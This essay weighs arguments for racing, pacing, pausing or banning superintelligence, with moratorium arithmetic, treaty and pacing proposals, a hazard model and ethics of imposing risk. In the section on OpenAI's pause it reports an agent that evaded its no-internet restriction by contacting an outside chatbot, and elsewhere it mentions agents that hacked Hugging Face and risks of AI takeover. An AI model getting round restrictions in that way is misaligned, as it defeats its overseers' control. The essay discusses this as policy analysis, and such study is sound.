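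Being replaceable also reduces the difference a person makes by doing useful work. If a safety researcher would make ten discoveries and a replacement nine, taking the job adds only one discovery. So people can't excuse the harm they do by saying they are replaceable and still take credit for all the good. It also matters where the replacement would come from. If the company would hire them from a nonprofit that does safety research, the nonprofit would lose a researcher. Hiring them from a more reckless company might benefit the world.

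Coxon was probably easy to replace, because he trained models and Hindustan Times describes him as one of hundreds of similar people in Silicon Valley. He had joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he moved from training models to safety research a week before he resigned, but the move didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom".

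Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’* reports his conclusion that even earnest safety work can't make developing human-level AI responsible without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes him as saying that racing to solve alignment should require "extraordinary confidence" that there is no better option.

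Coxon's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, so he probably did more to slow AI by leaving than he could have by staying. But his case is poor evidence that other worried employees should resign. His departure was news partly because two colleagues who were staying confirmed what he said, and the fiftieth such resignation would get much less attention.

Hubinger has reasons to stay at Anthropic even though he puts the risk above 10% within a decade. He leads the research that the company most needs to succeed, and whoever replaced him might be less worried or less able. He also says that the risk from present models is low and that he fears superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Someone who expects the danger to come later may think there is useful work to do first. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, is also staying for now,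 although Free Press Journal reports that he puts the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

Carlsmith cites Hubinger as someone who seems right to work at Anthropic. He thinks employees usually add to whatever their employer is doing, so people who join a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a particular person's work can have the opposite effect, and he knows people doing good safety work at companies he considers worse than Anthropic. So he doesn't think the decision to join depends on whether Anthropic is good for the world overall. He does worry that the company is attracting too many of the people who work on AI safety, and admits that he is adding to the problem.

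Bengio reaches the opposite conclusion and asks employees of frontier companies who truly put safety first to leave. He grants that employees there have far more information and resources than outsiders, and says he isn't judging those who stay. But he thinks their safety work isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of getting the next model ready to ship.

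Bengio offers people at frontier companies who worry about catastrophe another way to work on the problem. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that tests companies' AI systems. Comparing staying at a frontier company with doing nothing therefore makes staying look better than it is. But LawZero's systems will help only if they arrive in time and people choose to use them. And if everyone who worried about catastrophe left the frontier companies, the people still building superintelligence there would be less concerned about safety.

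Deciding this way means weighing only consequences. In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who hates chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job helping to develop them. If George refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job and make faster progress. Williams thought it was far from obvious that George should accept, because we have a special connection to our own actions that we do not have to a rival's. Coxon seems to have felt something similar. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as thinking, "I can't be part of this anymore".

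Carlsmith considers this kind of objection and has a fairly strong intuition that at least some people act rightly when they work at AI companies. The comparison with George is also imperfect, since George would be making weapons, whereas a safety researcher at Anthropic is trying to prevent the catastrophe. It is a much better fit for the engineers who make the models more capable.

### Money and other reasons to believe it

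People who build AI have strong reasons to want this argument to be right. According to Nolan, Anthropic was preparing in September 2026 for a stock market flotation that could value it at nearly $2 trillion. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000. Coxon left the company after only four months, two months before any of his shares vested.

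Carlsmith chose to accept shares for now. He acknowledges that they could bias his judgment and that what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world. But he wants the money, partly to donate and partly for his own freedom and security. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their shares had hardly any effect on their decisions, and that friends, status and a stable job were bigger sources of bias. Someone replied that people often don't notice what influences them.

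Bengio says he fell into motivated reasoning himself. For years he played down warnings that AI might be dangerous because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm, rather than for financial reasons.

An argument can be right even if the person making it is biased or profits from it. But bias is especially dangerous when the benefit is so small. In our example, if a lab thinks its own risk is 12% but the true figure is 22%, its joining brings no benefit, and most founders probably think they are more responsible than their competitors.

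One protection is for a developer to say in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic did some of this in 2023. It said that if AI safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, its job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. If the problem was nearly that hard, this might mean helping to halt AI progress while researchers worked on it. It also said that people should act as though they may be in one of these situations unless they have good evidence that they aren't. Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to align superintelligence, so it is reasonable to ask how close the company thinks it is to the point where it would stop.

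Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race alone, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has said he would stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of harmful intentions. If its intentions were unclear, he would first ask whether stopping would persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. A company that reasoned this way might keep building a possibly lethal AI because it expected the others not to stop, which is also why it joined the race.

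## Opposing or slowing development because waiting lowers the risk

Joe Carlsmith and Dario Amodei work at a company that builds AI partly because others will, and both would like everybody to slow down. So would the people who campaign for a worldwide ban. Bans, moratoriums and pacing (deliberately slowing development without stopping it) all rest on much the same argument:

1. If superintelligence wipes out humanity, nobody can undo it.
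2. If people delay superintelligence, they can still build it later.
3. Safety research during the delay makes it less likely to wipe out humanity.
4. So people should wait for as long as the extra safety is worth more than the benefits they lose.

The second claim isn't true for everybody, because people who die during a delay never get the benefits. But humanity as a whole can still build general AI later.

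Waiting can be worthwhile even if researchers only find out how dangerous AI is, without making it any safer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 2% or 50%, and a future without superintelligence would be 70% as good as one in which it works. Building now is worth 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.74, slightly more than the 0.7 from never building. But if people first learned which figure was right, they could build at 2% and refrain at 50%, which is worth 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.84. They should wait to find out unless the delay would destroy more than about 12% of that value.

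How much a delay helps depends on how productive safety research is and on whether everybody waits. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% now and would be 10% after a five-year moratorium, but 30% if somebody cheats and builds superintelligence. The moratorium lowers the total risk as long as the chance of cheating is below 50%. If five years of research would reduce the risk only to 18%, enforcement has to be better, because the chance of cheating must be below about 17%.

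### From a worldwide ban to a slower pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it would cause human extinction if people built it with "anything remotely like current techniques". Someone who believes this can reject building it now without knowing how fast safety research is progressing, because almost any alternative is better than near-certain death.

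But Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is about present methods, and they don't want to give up superintelligence permanently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, said in 2024 that it would be tragic if humanity never built AI smarter than people.

Four MIRI researchers drafted a treaty for such a halt in November 2025. They think a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify it. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

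Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations (basic arithmetic steps). Runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The 10^24 limit is low, as training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make AI more capable without larger training runs. People could still use existing AI. The halt might last for decades.

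The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and sets no date for lifting it. The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supported doing so. Scientific agreement could take five years or never come, depending on how research progresses and who decides whether scientists agree. The requirement for public support is about consent, so it would apply even if superintelligence were perfectly safe.

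In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development without stopping it. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that the agents that hacked Hugging Face behaved like a fanatical collective. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

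Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for alignment, testing, working out what happens inside models and running AI companies more carefully.

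Amodei's plan is for outside evaluators to work inside each AI company, for companies in democracies to agree on limits, and for the United States to seek an agreement with China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds that the law should set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. But Amodei still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

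Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%, two and a half times the risk at which MIRI's researchers would halt development. He reaches a milder conclusion partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first and believes that careful developers can make the risk very small. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

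His remark about the gold mine supports a pause more strongly than he seems to realize. If researchers have an almost endless amount to learn from existing models, they don't yet need more powerful ones to study.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Its plan involves a temporary pause agreed between the United States and China. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people have to avoid the risks if they want the abundance.

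The group has also suggested what the United States could do alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, has four options:

- Pause all improvement of frontier models for a while, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Make companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
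- Let companies use AI for AI research only if it is at least nine months old.
- Cap the existential risk that each company may create, at perhaps 1% a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

The authors consider the last option the best but the hardest to carry out. They admit that a 1% risk per month is enormous. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1% a month is about 14,000 times that rate. In their example, the cap lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40%, which is still four times what MIRI's researchers call unacceptable. They would prefer an international agreement, which could provide years or even decades more time.

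The think tank IFP proposes slowing AI development only if a company crosses certain thresholds. Experts would set these after deciding which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. Policymakers would encourage a company that crossed one to move resources into safety or into new uses of existing AI.

### How much a year could buy

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned the AI Futures Project's suggestions into a mathematical model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it beats top human experts at practically everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control.

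Gan uses hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe if none has happened yet. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the hazards add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For a probability of 75%, e^(−H) must be 0.25, so H is ln 4, or about 1.386. Halving every monthly hazard would halve H to about 0.693 and lower the probability to 50%.

At any moment, the hazard is

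(danger of running the current AI + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. What researchers learn about early models goes on protecting people from later ones.

A regulator promises a risk ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard to about 5% a month for three companies together, or 1.6% each. Under the deadline, no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival country would need about a year to catch up.

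Without any safety knowledge, the hazard of running the final AI would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Each halving takes about three months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety, so the work would take at least 17 months. The lab has 30 months (the usual 18 plus 12 more). If safety research were half as productive, the work would take at least 34 months, and no rule could bring the hazard down to the ceiling in time.

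Gan's main policy is to learn first and then develop AI at the usual speed. For a year, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can then follow its original development path with an eighth of it instead of half, and use the rest for safety or for customers.

| What the lab does | Productivity of safety research (benchmark = 1) | Chance of catastrophe | Value of services lost over five years |
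|---|---|---|---|
| Develops AI at full speed | 1 | 75% | none |
| Learns for 12 months, then puts all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| Learns for 12 months, then puts all spare computing power into safety | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Learns for 7.5 months, then splits spare computing power between safety and customers | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

In Gan's model, cutting the risk from 75% to 8% would leave customers with no AI services for the first two and a half years. They would lose 13% of five years' services, and the loss is that small only because AI services grow so fast in the model that the first two years provide about 7% of the total. A company with no customers for that long would struggle to buy more chips, yet Gan assumes that its computing power keeps growing.

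Gan's rule that a month of delay should remove more danger than it adds becomes

(safety knowledge gained per month) × (hazard still ahead) > (hazard of the current AI per month).

At the start, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right side is 0.002. The first month of waiting lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. But from month 15.9 of the 18, another month of waiting adds more danger than it removes, because the current AI is very dangerous by then and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

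The AI Futures Project most wants extra time near the end, when the risk is highest and smarter AI can help with safety research. In Gan's model, a later pause is better only if later research is more productive and early knowledge loses its value. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Even then the timing makes little difference, since starting in month 9.2 leaves a 27% risk and starting immediately leaves 30%.

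All these figures come from judgment. Gan took the 75%, the 18 months and the one-year lead from the AI Futures Project's example. The most important number is the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured. Gan derived the benchmark figure, 8.3% of the remaining hazard removed each month, from the project's guess of a 40% risk under regulation, treating that regulation as a 12-month pause, so the figure is no more reliable than the guess.

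If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can increase the danger, because people live with each dangerous model for longer. In that case, the AI Futures Project's minimum shares for customers and safety raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule limiting companies to older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points.

The speed at which safety research reduces the risk also affects the argument about people alive today. Gan's figure of 8.3% of the remaining risk a month amounts to 64% a year, compared with 10% a year in many of Bostrom's examples. At a 20% risk, someone who counts only existing people should wait eight months at Bostrom's rate, but about two years at Gan's. People who agree about whose lives count may therefore disagree about how long to wait only because they expect safety research to progress at different speeds.

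### OpenAI's 11-day pause

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and then started again. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* describes what went wrong. On September 20, OpenAI asked an AI agent to find obscure information without using the internet. The agent looked for ways around its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. It tested the chatbot with a simple question about France, then sent it 18 requests for help with the task. OpenAI's automatic safety switch didn't go off, and staff stopped the test by hand two and a half hours after an alert.

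OpenAI halted that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system for other gaps. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, which adds that OpenAI can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Training restarted on October 1 without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* says the company hasn't specified what improvements would justify restoring it.

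This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited the Hugging Face hack and early signs that the company's next model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. Anthropic responded that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

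So a company can stop in the middle of a race, for a stated reason, and start again once it thinks it has dealt with the problem. But OpenAI set its own condition and decided whether it had met it. Eleven days may be long enough to repair a network, but far too short to make much progress on alignment. The repairs were also incomplete. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that three weeks after the restart, two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

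OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company didn't know whether other labs were working to similar standards. It wants shared standards, so that careful companies don't fall behind, and limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. It would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control.

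OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a common yardstick, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Pachocki admits that labs' figures are hard to compare and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. AI could therefore become much more capable without exceeding a limit based on perplexity alone. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and says the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

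### If rivals catch up

The most common objection to slowing down is that others will continue. MIRI's researchers agree that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. They think a deal between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. This is why they want a worldwide treaty.

The AI Futures Project is more hopeful about the United States acting alone. It estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. The United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. Racing might not protect the lead, since American companies' security is too weak to stop a determined government from stealing their models.

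The shorter the lead, the more productive safety research has to be. If the deadline in Gan's model is six months instead of 12, a lab has 24 months to do at least 17 months of safety work, so its research has to be at least 72% as productive as the benchmark, up from 57%. A country that sped up again to stay ahead would be rushing just as AI was becoming most dangerous.

An agreement would avoid this problem, and a mutual halt can be in both countries' interests if they fear catastrophe enough. Neither government has shown much sign of wanting one. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

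China has some reason to be suspicious. Amodei wants it to cooperate on safety, but he also wants to deny it advanced chips and keep it from overtaking the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain from such a deal. MIRI's treaty would offer China more, since the United States would have to give up its lead, but that makes it harder to get Washington to agree.

### Pauses that come at the wrong time or never end

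A pause can come too early to be useful. If Amodei is right about 2023, the six-month halt the Future of Life Institute wanted that year would have achieved little. The AI Futures Project's staff disagree about whether to slow down aggressively now. Some think it would clearly be good, while others think it would make little difference or help only slightly. They are confident only about slowing down once AI can fully automate software engineering, and their median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

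But waiting for the perfect moment to halt development is risky too. The government might change its mind, or companies might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that AI had reached the first. Starting early also gives officials practice. MIRI's researchers add that a halt gets harder to enforce as chips spread and AI speeds up its own development.

A pause can also leave companies with a large stock of unused computing power. The AI Futures Project warns that this could lead to a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. In Gan's model, the extra computing power can help, because the lab gets through the later stages faster and spends less time with very dangerous AI. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points even if safety researchers learn nothing from it, but a pause that teaches them nothing raises the risk if it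 starts after month 12.8. These results rest on the assumption that rushing isn't more dangerous in itself, which people who worry about unused computing power doubt.

A temporary halt could also become permanent, because officials are rarely blamed for a technology that nobody built, and scientists might never reach the consensus that the 2025 statement requires. But supporters of a halt don't have to be certain that it would end. Suppose a moratorium would cut the risk from 20% to 5%, and never building superintelligence would be half as good as building it successfully. Ignoring losses from the delay itself, the moratorium is then worthwhile if the chance of its becoming permanent is below a third. For someone who thinks humanity would lose 90% of its potential without superintelligence, the limit is about 18%.

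### Watching chips and researchers

Enforcing a ban could require a lot of surveillance. Under MIRI's treaty, intelligence agencies and police would search for AI chips by tracing sales, monitoring electricity use and talking to whistleblowers. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips they found. If anyone kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition could impose sanctions or disrupt the project.

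The treaty proposal acknowledges that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, putting sensitive information at risk, hurting industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian government. But it argues that racing towards superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarianism, as well as of extinction.

Few people would face inspections under the treaty. Frontier AI requires thousands of expensive, specialized chips, and the treaty would exempt anyone with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

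The limits on research should worry scientists more than they worry developers who copy existing systems, because scientists would face legal bans on some kinds of work and interviews to check that they were complying. It is harder for a government to tell what somebody is thinking about than to count chips. If researchers found better algorithms anyway, smaller groups of chips would become dangerous, and inspectors would have to watch more people. A halt that lasted for decades might therefore become more intrusive over time.

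Pacing needs less surveillance because auditors would mostly watch a few large companies, but they would still have trouble telling safety research from research that makes AI more capable. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety results and most of the code, so that a company that cheated would be helping its competitors. The group also admits that a government could use a cap on risk to punish a company it disliked, because the cap depends on assessors' opinions. Fixed shares of computing power are harder to abuse.

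### Whether safety work leads to bigger failures

Everyone who wants more time for safety research assumes that the research helps. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that it might make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

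The argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly suffer a serious safety failure, for example one that directly kills 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We shouldn't do things that we expect to make matters worse.

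Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that safety will improve fast enough, relative to the growing danger, to keep AI from ever failing badly. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety requires ever greater precision, whereas almost any misuse of great power does damage. Even if AI helped with safety, the balance between protection and danger would fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough for a catastrophe.

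People who favor waiting respond in a similar way to those who hope to limit the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. They add that mitigation cannot bring back people the failure has already killed.

A better reply is that every failure matters, not just the first. Suppose a terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack to succeed will be much bigger, but you should obviously still save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this example but don't think it settles the case of AI, because we can't be sure that the later disasters will happen whatever we do. A small early disaster might lead people to prevent the larger ones.

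The third premise therefore matters only if an early failure would make people stop or change course. If companies would carry on regardless, AI will become just as powerful without safety research, and the research can only help. The argument also doesn't count against a halt, which is like persuading the climber to come down rather than giving her chalk to go higher. The three philosophers mention a ban on some AI research as one possible implication of their view. The argument is more of a problem for pacing, which gives developers time to make AI safer and then lets them continue.

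Events in 2026 give the argument some support. The Hugging Face hack hurt nobody, but it helped persuade Amodei and OpenAI to slow down. If better safeguards had prevented it, both might have kept going at full speed until a more capable system failed. That is a good reason to investigate small failures and publish the results, as METR did after the hack, but not to leave out safeguards, because nobody can be sure that the first failure will be small.

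## Opposing development because nobody may impose the risk

The case for waiting rests on a comparison of outcomes, so it fails if building now looks like a good enough bet. Some people would object even then, because they think AI companies have no right to risk other people's lives, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would probably extend the patient's life.

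Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family says no. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, unlike the driver, has asked few, if any, of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

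The jump is a terrible bet, so the family could refuse without mentioning consent. But if it would get a sick passenger to hospital in time to save her life, it might be a good bet, and the driver should still ask for the family's consent.

Written out, the argument is:

1. Companies that build general AI expose everyone to a serious risk of death.
2. Most people have not agreed to this and cannot avoid it.
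3. Nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death without their agreement, even if the expected benefits are greater.
4. So companies may not build general AI, and governments may stop them.

This argument doesn't depend on the value of success, B in the earlier rule, so someone who accepts its premises must oppose building AI even if they expect it to cure aging. The argument does require believing that AI poses some risk, because the objection would not apply to an AI that endangered nobody.

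### The trouble with driving

Without the word "serious," the argument would also forbid driving, since every driver slightly raises the chance that a stranger dies.

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker uses this problem to defend building general AI. He thinks deontologists, who believe some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, can hardly oppose AI without hypocrisy, because they drive to work and might give people the flu, which also puts others at risk. If they reply that those risks are tiny, he says, they are arguing about numbers and have conceded the case to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter.

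That last step doesn't follow. The legal blood alcohol limit for drivers is a number, but a drunk driver can't avoid conviction by showing that the trip did more good than harm. Still, Decker is right that opponents have to explain where they set the limit.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. He doubted that believers in natural rights could set a cut-off, because any cut-off looks arbitrary in a tradition that says stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

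Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, describes two further problems with cut-offs. Suppose we may impose any risk below one in 500,000. A man picks one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping neighbor. The risk is one in 600,000, so the cut-off permits it, but he has obviously wronged her. Or suppose a factory owner can dump poison in a pond, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming one neighbor, or in a river, with a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people. A cut-off between those two risks permits only the river, although dumping there has about a 63% chance of harming somebody.

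Smith proposes asking how abnormal circumstances would have to be for the harm to happen, as well as how probable the harm is. A toaster kills the neighbors only if something goes wrong, but in Russian roulette the cylinder can stop at the bullet without anything going wrong. By this test, the risk from general AI looks more like roulette to people who think catastrophe normally happens when nobody has solved alignment, and closer to the toaster's risk to people who think catastrophe would take a strange series of failures.

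### Fair exchanges of risk

Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to have others put us at risk, and asks when that right is overridden. Total benefits that outweigh the total risks aren't enough, because one person could then bear all the risk while another took the profit. But we can't require each risk to benefit the person who bears it, because a stranger's driving puts me at risk without benefiting me.

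Hansson answers that people exchange risks. For example, we let each other drive, and I may live near a factory that makes things you use while you live near one that makes things I use. He adds that the exchange must be fair, because otherwise a society could give all the dangerous work to a lower class that gained almost nothing from it. Under his rule, we may put someone at risk only as part of a fair exchange of risks and benefits that leaves her better off.

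General AI fits Hansson's rule poorly at present, because ordinary people impose no comparable risk on AI companies in return. But the rule doesn't require everybody's agreement, which would let any one person stop everyone else from driving. The rule could permit general AI even if nobody had asked the public, provided that the odds were good for each person and companies shared the gains fairly.

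### Whose complaint is strongest

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. On their view, people can object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection takes priority. We may not kill one man to spare ten million people slight discomfort, because none of them has a complaint as strong as his.

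In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) uses air travel to explain how contractualists disagree about risk. Suppose ten million people who never fly live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by falling debris. If we assess complaints before anyone is hurt, each person's is tiny, and passengers have a stronger complaint against a ban. If we assess them afterwards, somebody will almost certainly have suffered an injury far worse than a missed flight, so air travel seems wrong. Endörfer prefers to assess complaints afterwards, and argues that flying can still be permissible on this approach if airlines properly compensate the injured.

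Extinction differs from falling debris in that either everyone dies or nobody does. If the risk is 10%, there is a 90% chance that nobody will have a complaint. Endörfer accepts that even those who judge afterwards might discount a harm that probably won't happen. On either view, each person's complaint might then be about a 10% chance of death, 100,000 times the risk from the planes.

But a contractualist must also consider the people who would lose from a ban. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a healthy woman with 50 years left loses five expected years if a company builds general AI. A dying man who would gain 50 years if the AI were safe loses 45 expected years if nobody builds it. His complaint is stronger if AI has more than about an 11% chance of arriving in time to save him. Contractualism therefore supports a ban in this case only if her claim not to be killed is stronger than his claim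 to be saved.

### What makes AI different from driving

Drivers accept risks from each other, and nearly everyone benefits somewhat from roads. AI companies could make the same argument for general AI, since most people would share in new medicines and greater wealth.

One difference is the size of the risk. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one in 7,000. A 10% chance of extinction is about 700 times as large. The prospect of shared benefits partly offsets this difference, because a person might reasonably accept a bigger risk for a much bigger gain. But people are entitled to refuse such an offer even if it is a good one.

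The risks could also add up across releases. Scott Aaronson has said that a 2% chance of extinction wouldn't be enough reason to halt AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them, so people would need to agree to the whole series.

People also can't opt out of the risk. In one of the cases Endörfer discusses, an Amish farmer called Jeb loses an arm to debris from a plane. Free flights would be no use to Jeb, but he could at least have moved house, whereas nobody can move away from a superintelligence. Sharing the benefits of AI doesn't answer this objection, because a person who doesn't want to live to 1,000 can refuse life-extending treatment but not the risk. People who want to take the gamble could make a similar complaint about a ban, since they can't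 take it alone.

The objection to private gain is easier to answer. Hansson thinks it matters whether someone risks their own life or somebody else's to earn a fortune. AI founders risk both, and stand to gain far more than most people. But a government could tax the profits and share them out. The objection is therefore to who owns AI companies and how they distribute the money, and it would disappear if they gave enough of it away.

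Irreversibility is a bigger problem, because the usual remedy is to pay the victims, and an extinction would leave nobody to pay. Nozick suggests that where death makes compensation impossible, the next best thing might be to pay everyone who bears the risk. US agencies value preventing one death at over $10 million, which implies at least $100,000 per person for a 1% risk. Paying every American that much would cost about $34 trillion, roughly what the country produces in a year.

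Companies might reply that longer lives would compensate people for the risk. Nozick distinguishes between compensation that leaves people only just glad that something happened and the compensation they would have negotiated beforehand. AI companies haven't negotiated with anybody, so people might have demanded more, even if they turned out to be glad.

### The people a ban would leave to die

Death from old age is irreversible too, and a ban would affect people who never agreed to it. Like Bostrom, Decker says that we will all die anyway unless somebody builds AGI. He adds that inaction is a sort of action, which would mean that someone who prevents a cure for aging imposes death just as an AI company might.

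Most people think killing someone is worse than failing to save them. A doctor may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, even though five people then die instead of one. Anyone who agrees should give more weight to the deaths that AI causes than to the deaths it could have prevented.

How much more weight makes a big difference. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, successful AI would add G years, and each year lost through killing counts k times as much as a year lost through failing to save someone. Building is then acceptable if the risk of extinction is below

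G / (G + 40k).

If k is 1, this gives the cut-offs from Bostrom's simplest model. The figures for G come from the same model.

| Weight on killing (k) | Highest acceptable risk if AI adds 1,360 years | Highest acceptable risk if AI adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 5% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |

This also answers Decker's point about numbers. A person who sets k at 100 is arguing about probabilities but isn't a consequentialist in his sense, because they care whether a death is a killing. Someone who thinks killing is never justified in effect makes k infinite, so their cut-off is zero, which would again forbid driving.

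The distinction between killing and letting die clearly counts against a company building AI, because the company may kill people if it builds and only fails to save them if it doesn't. The distinction supports a government ban less clearly, because a ban stops somebody else from attempting a rescue. Holding back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns looks much more like killing than staying on the beach does. But it would be right to hold back a lifeguard who was about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of other swimmers, and opponents of AI think a ban is more like that.

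This objection applies less clearly to a company that builds because others will. In the earlier example, a careful lab lowered the total risk from 22% to 20% by joining the race. But the lab had a one-in-five chance of winning and a 12% risk if it won, so there was a 2.4% chance that its own AI would kill everybody.

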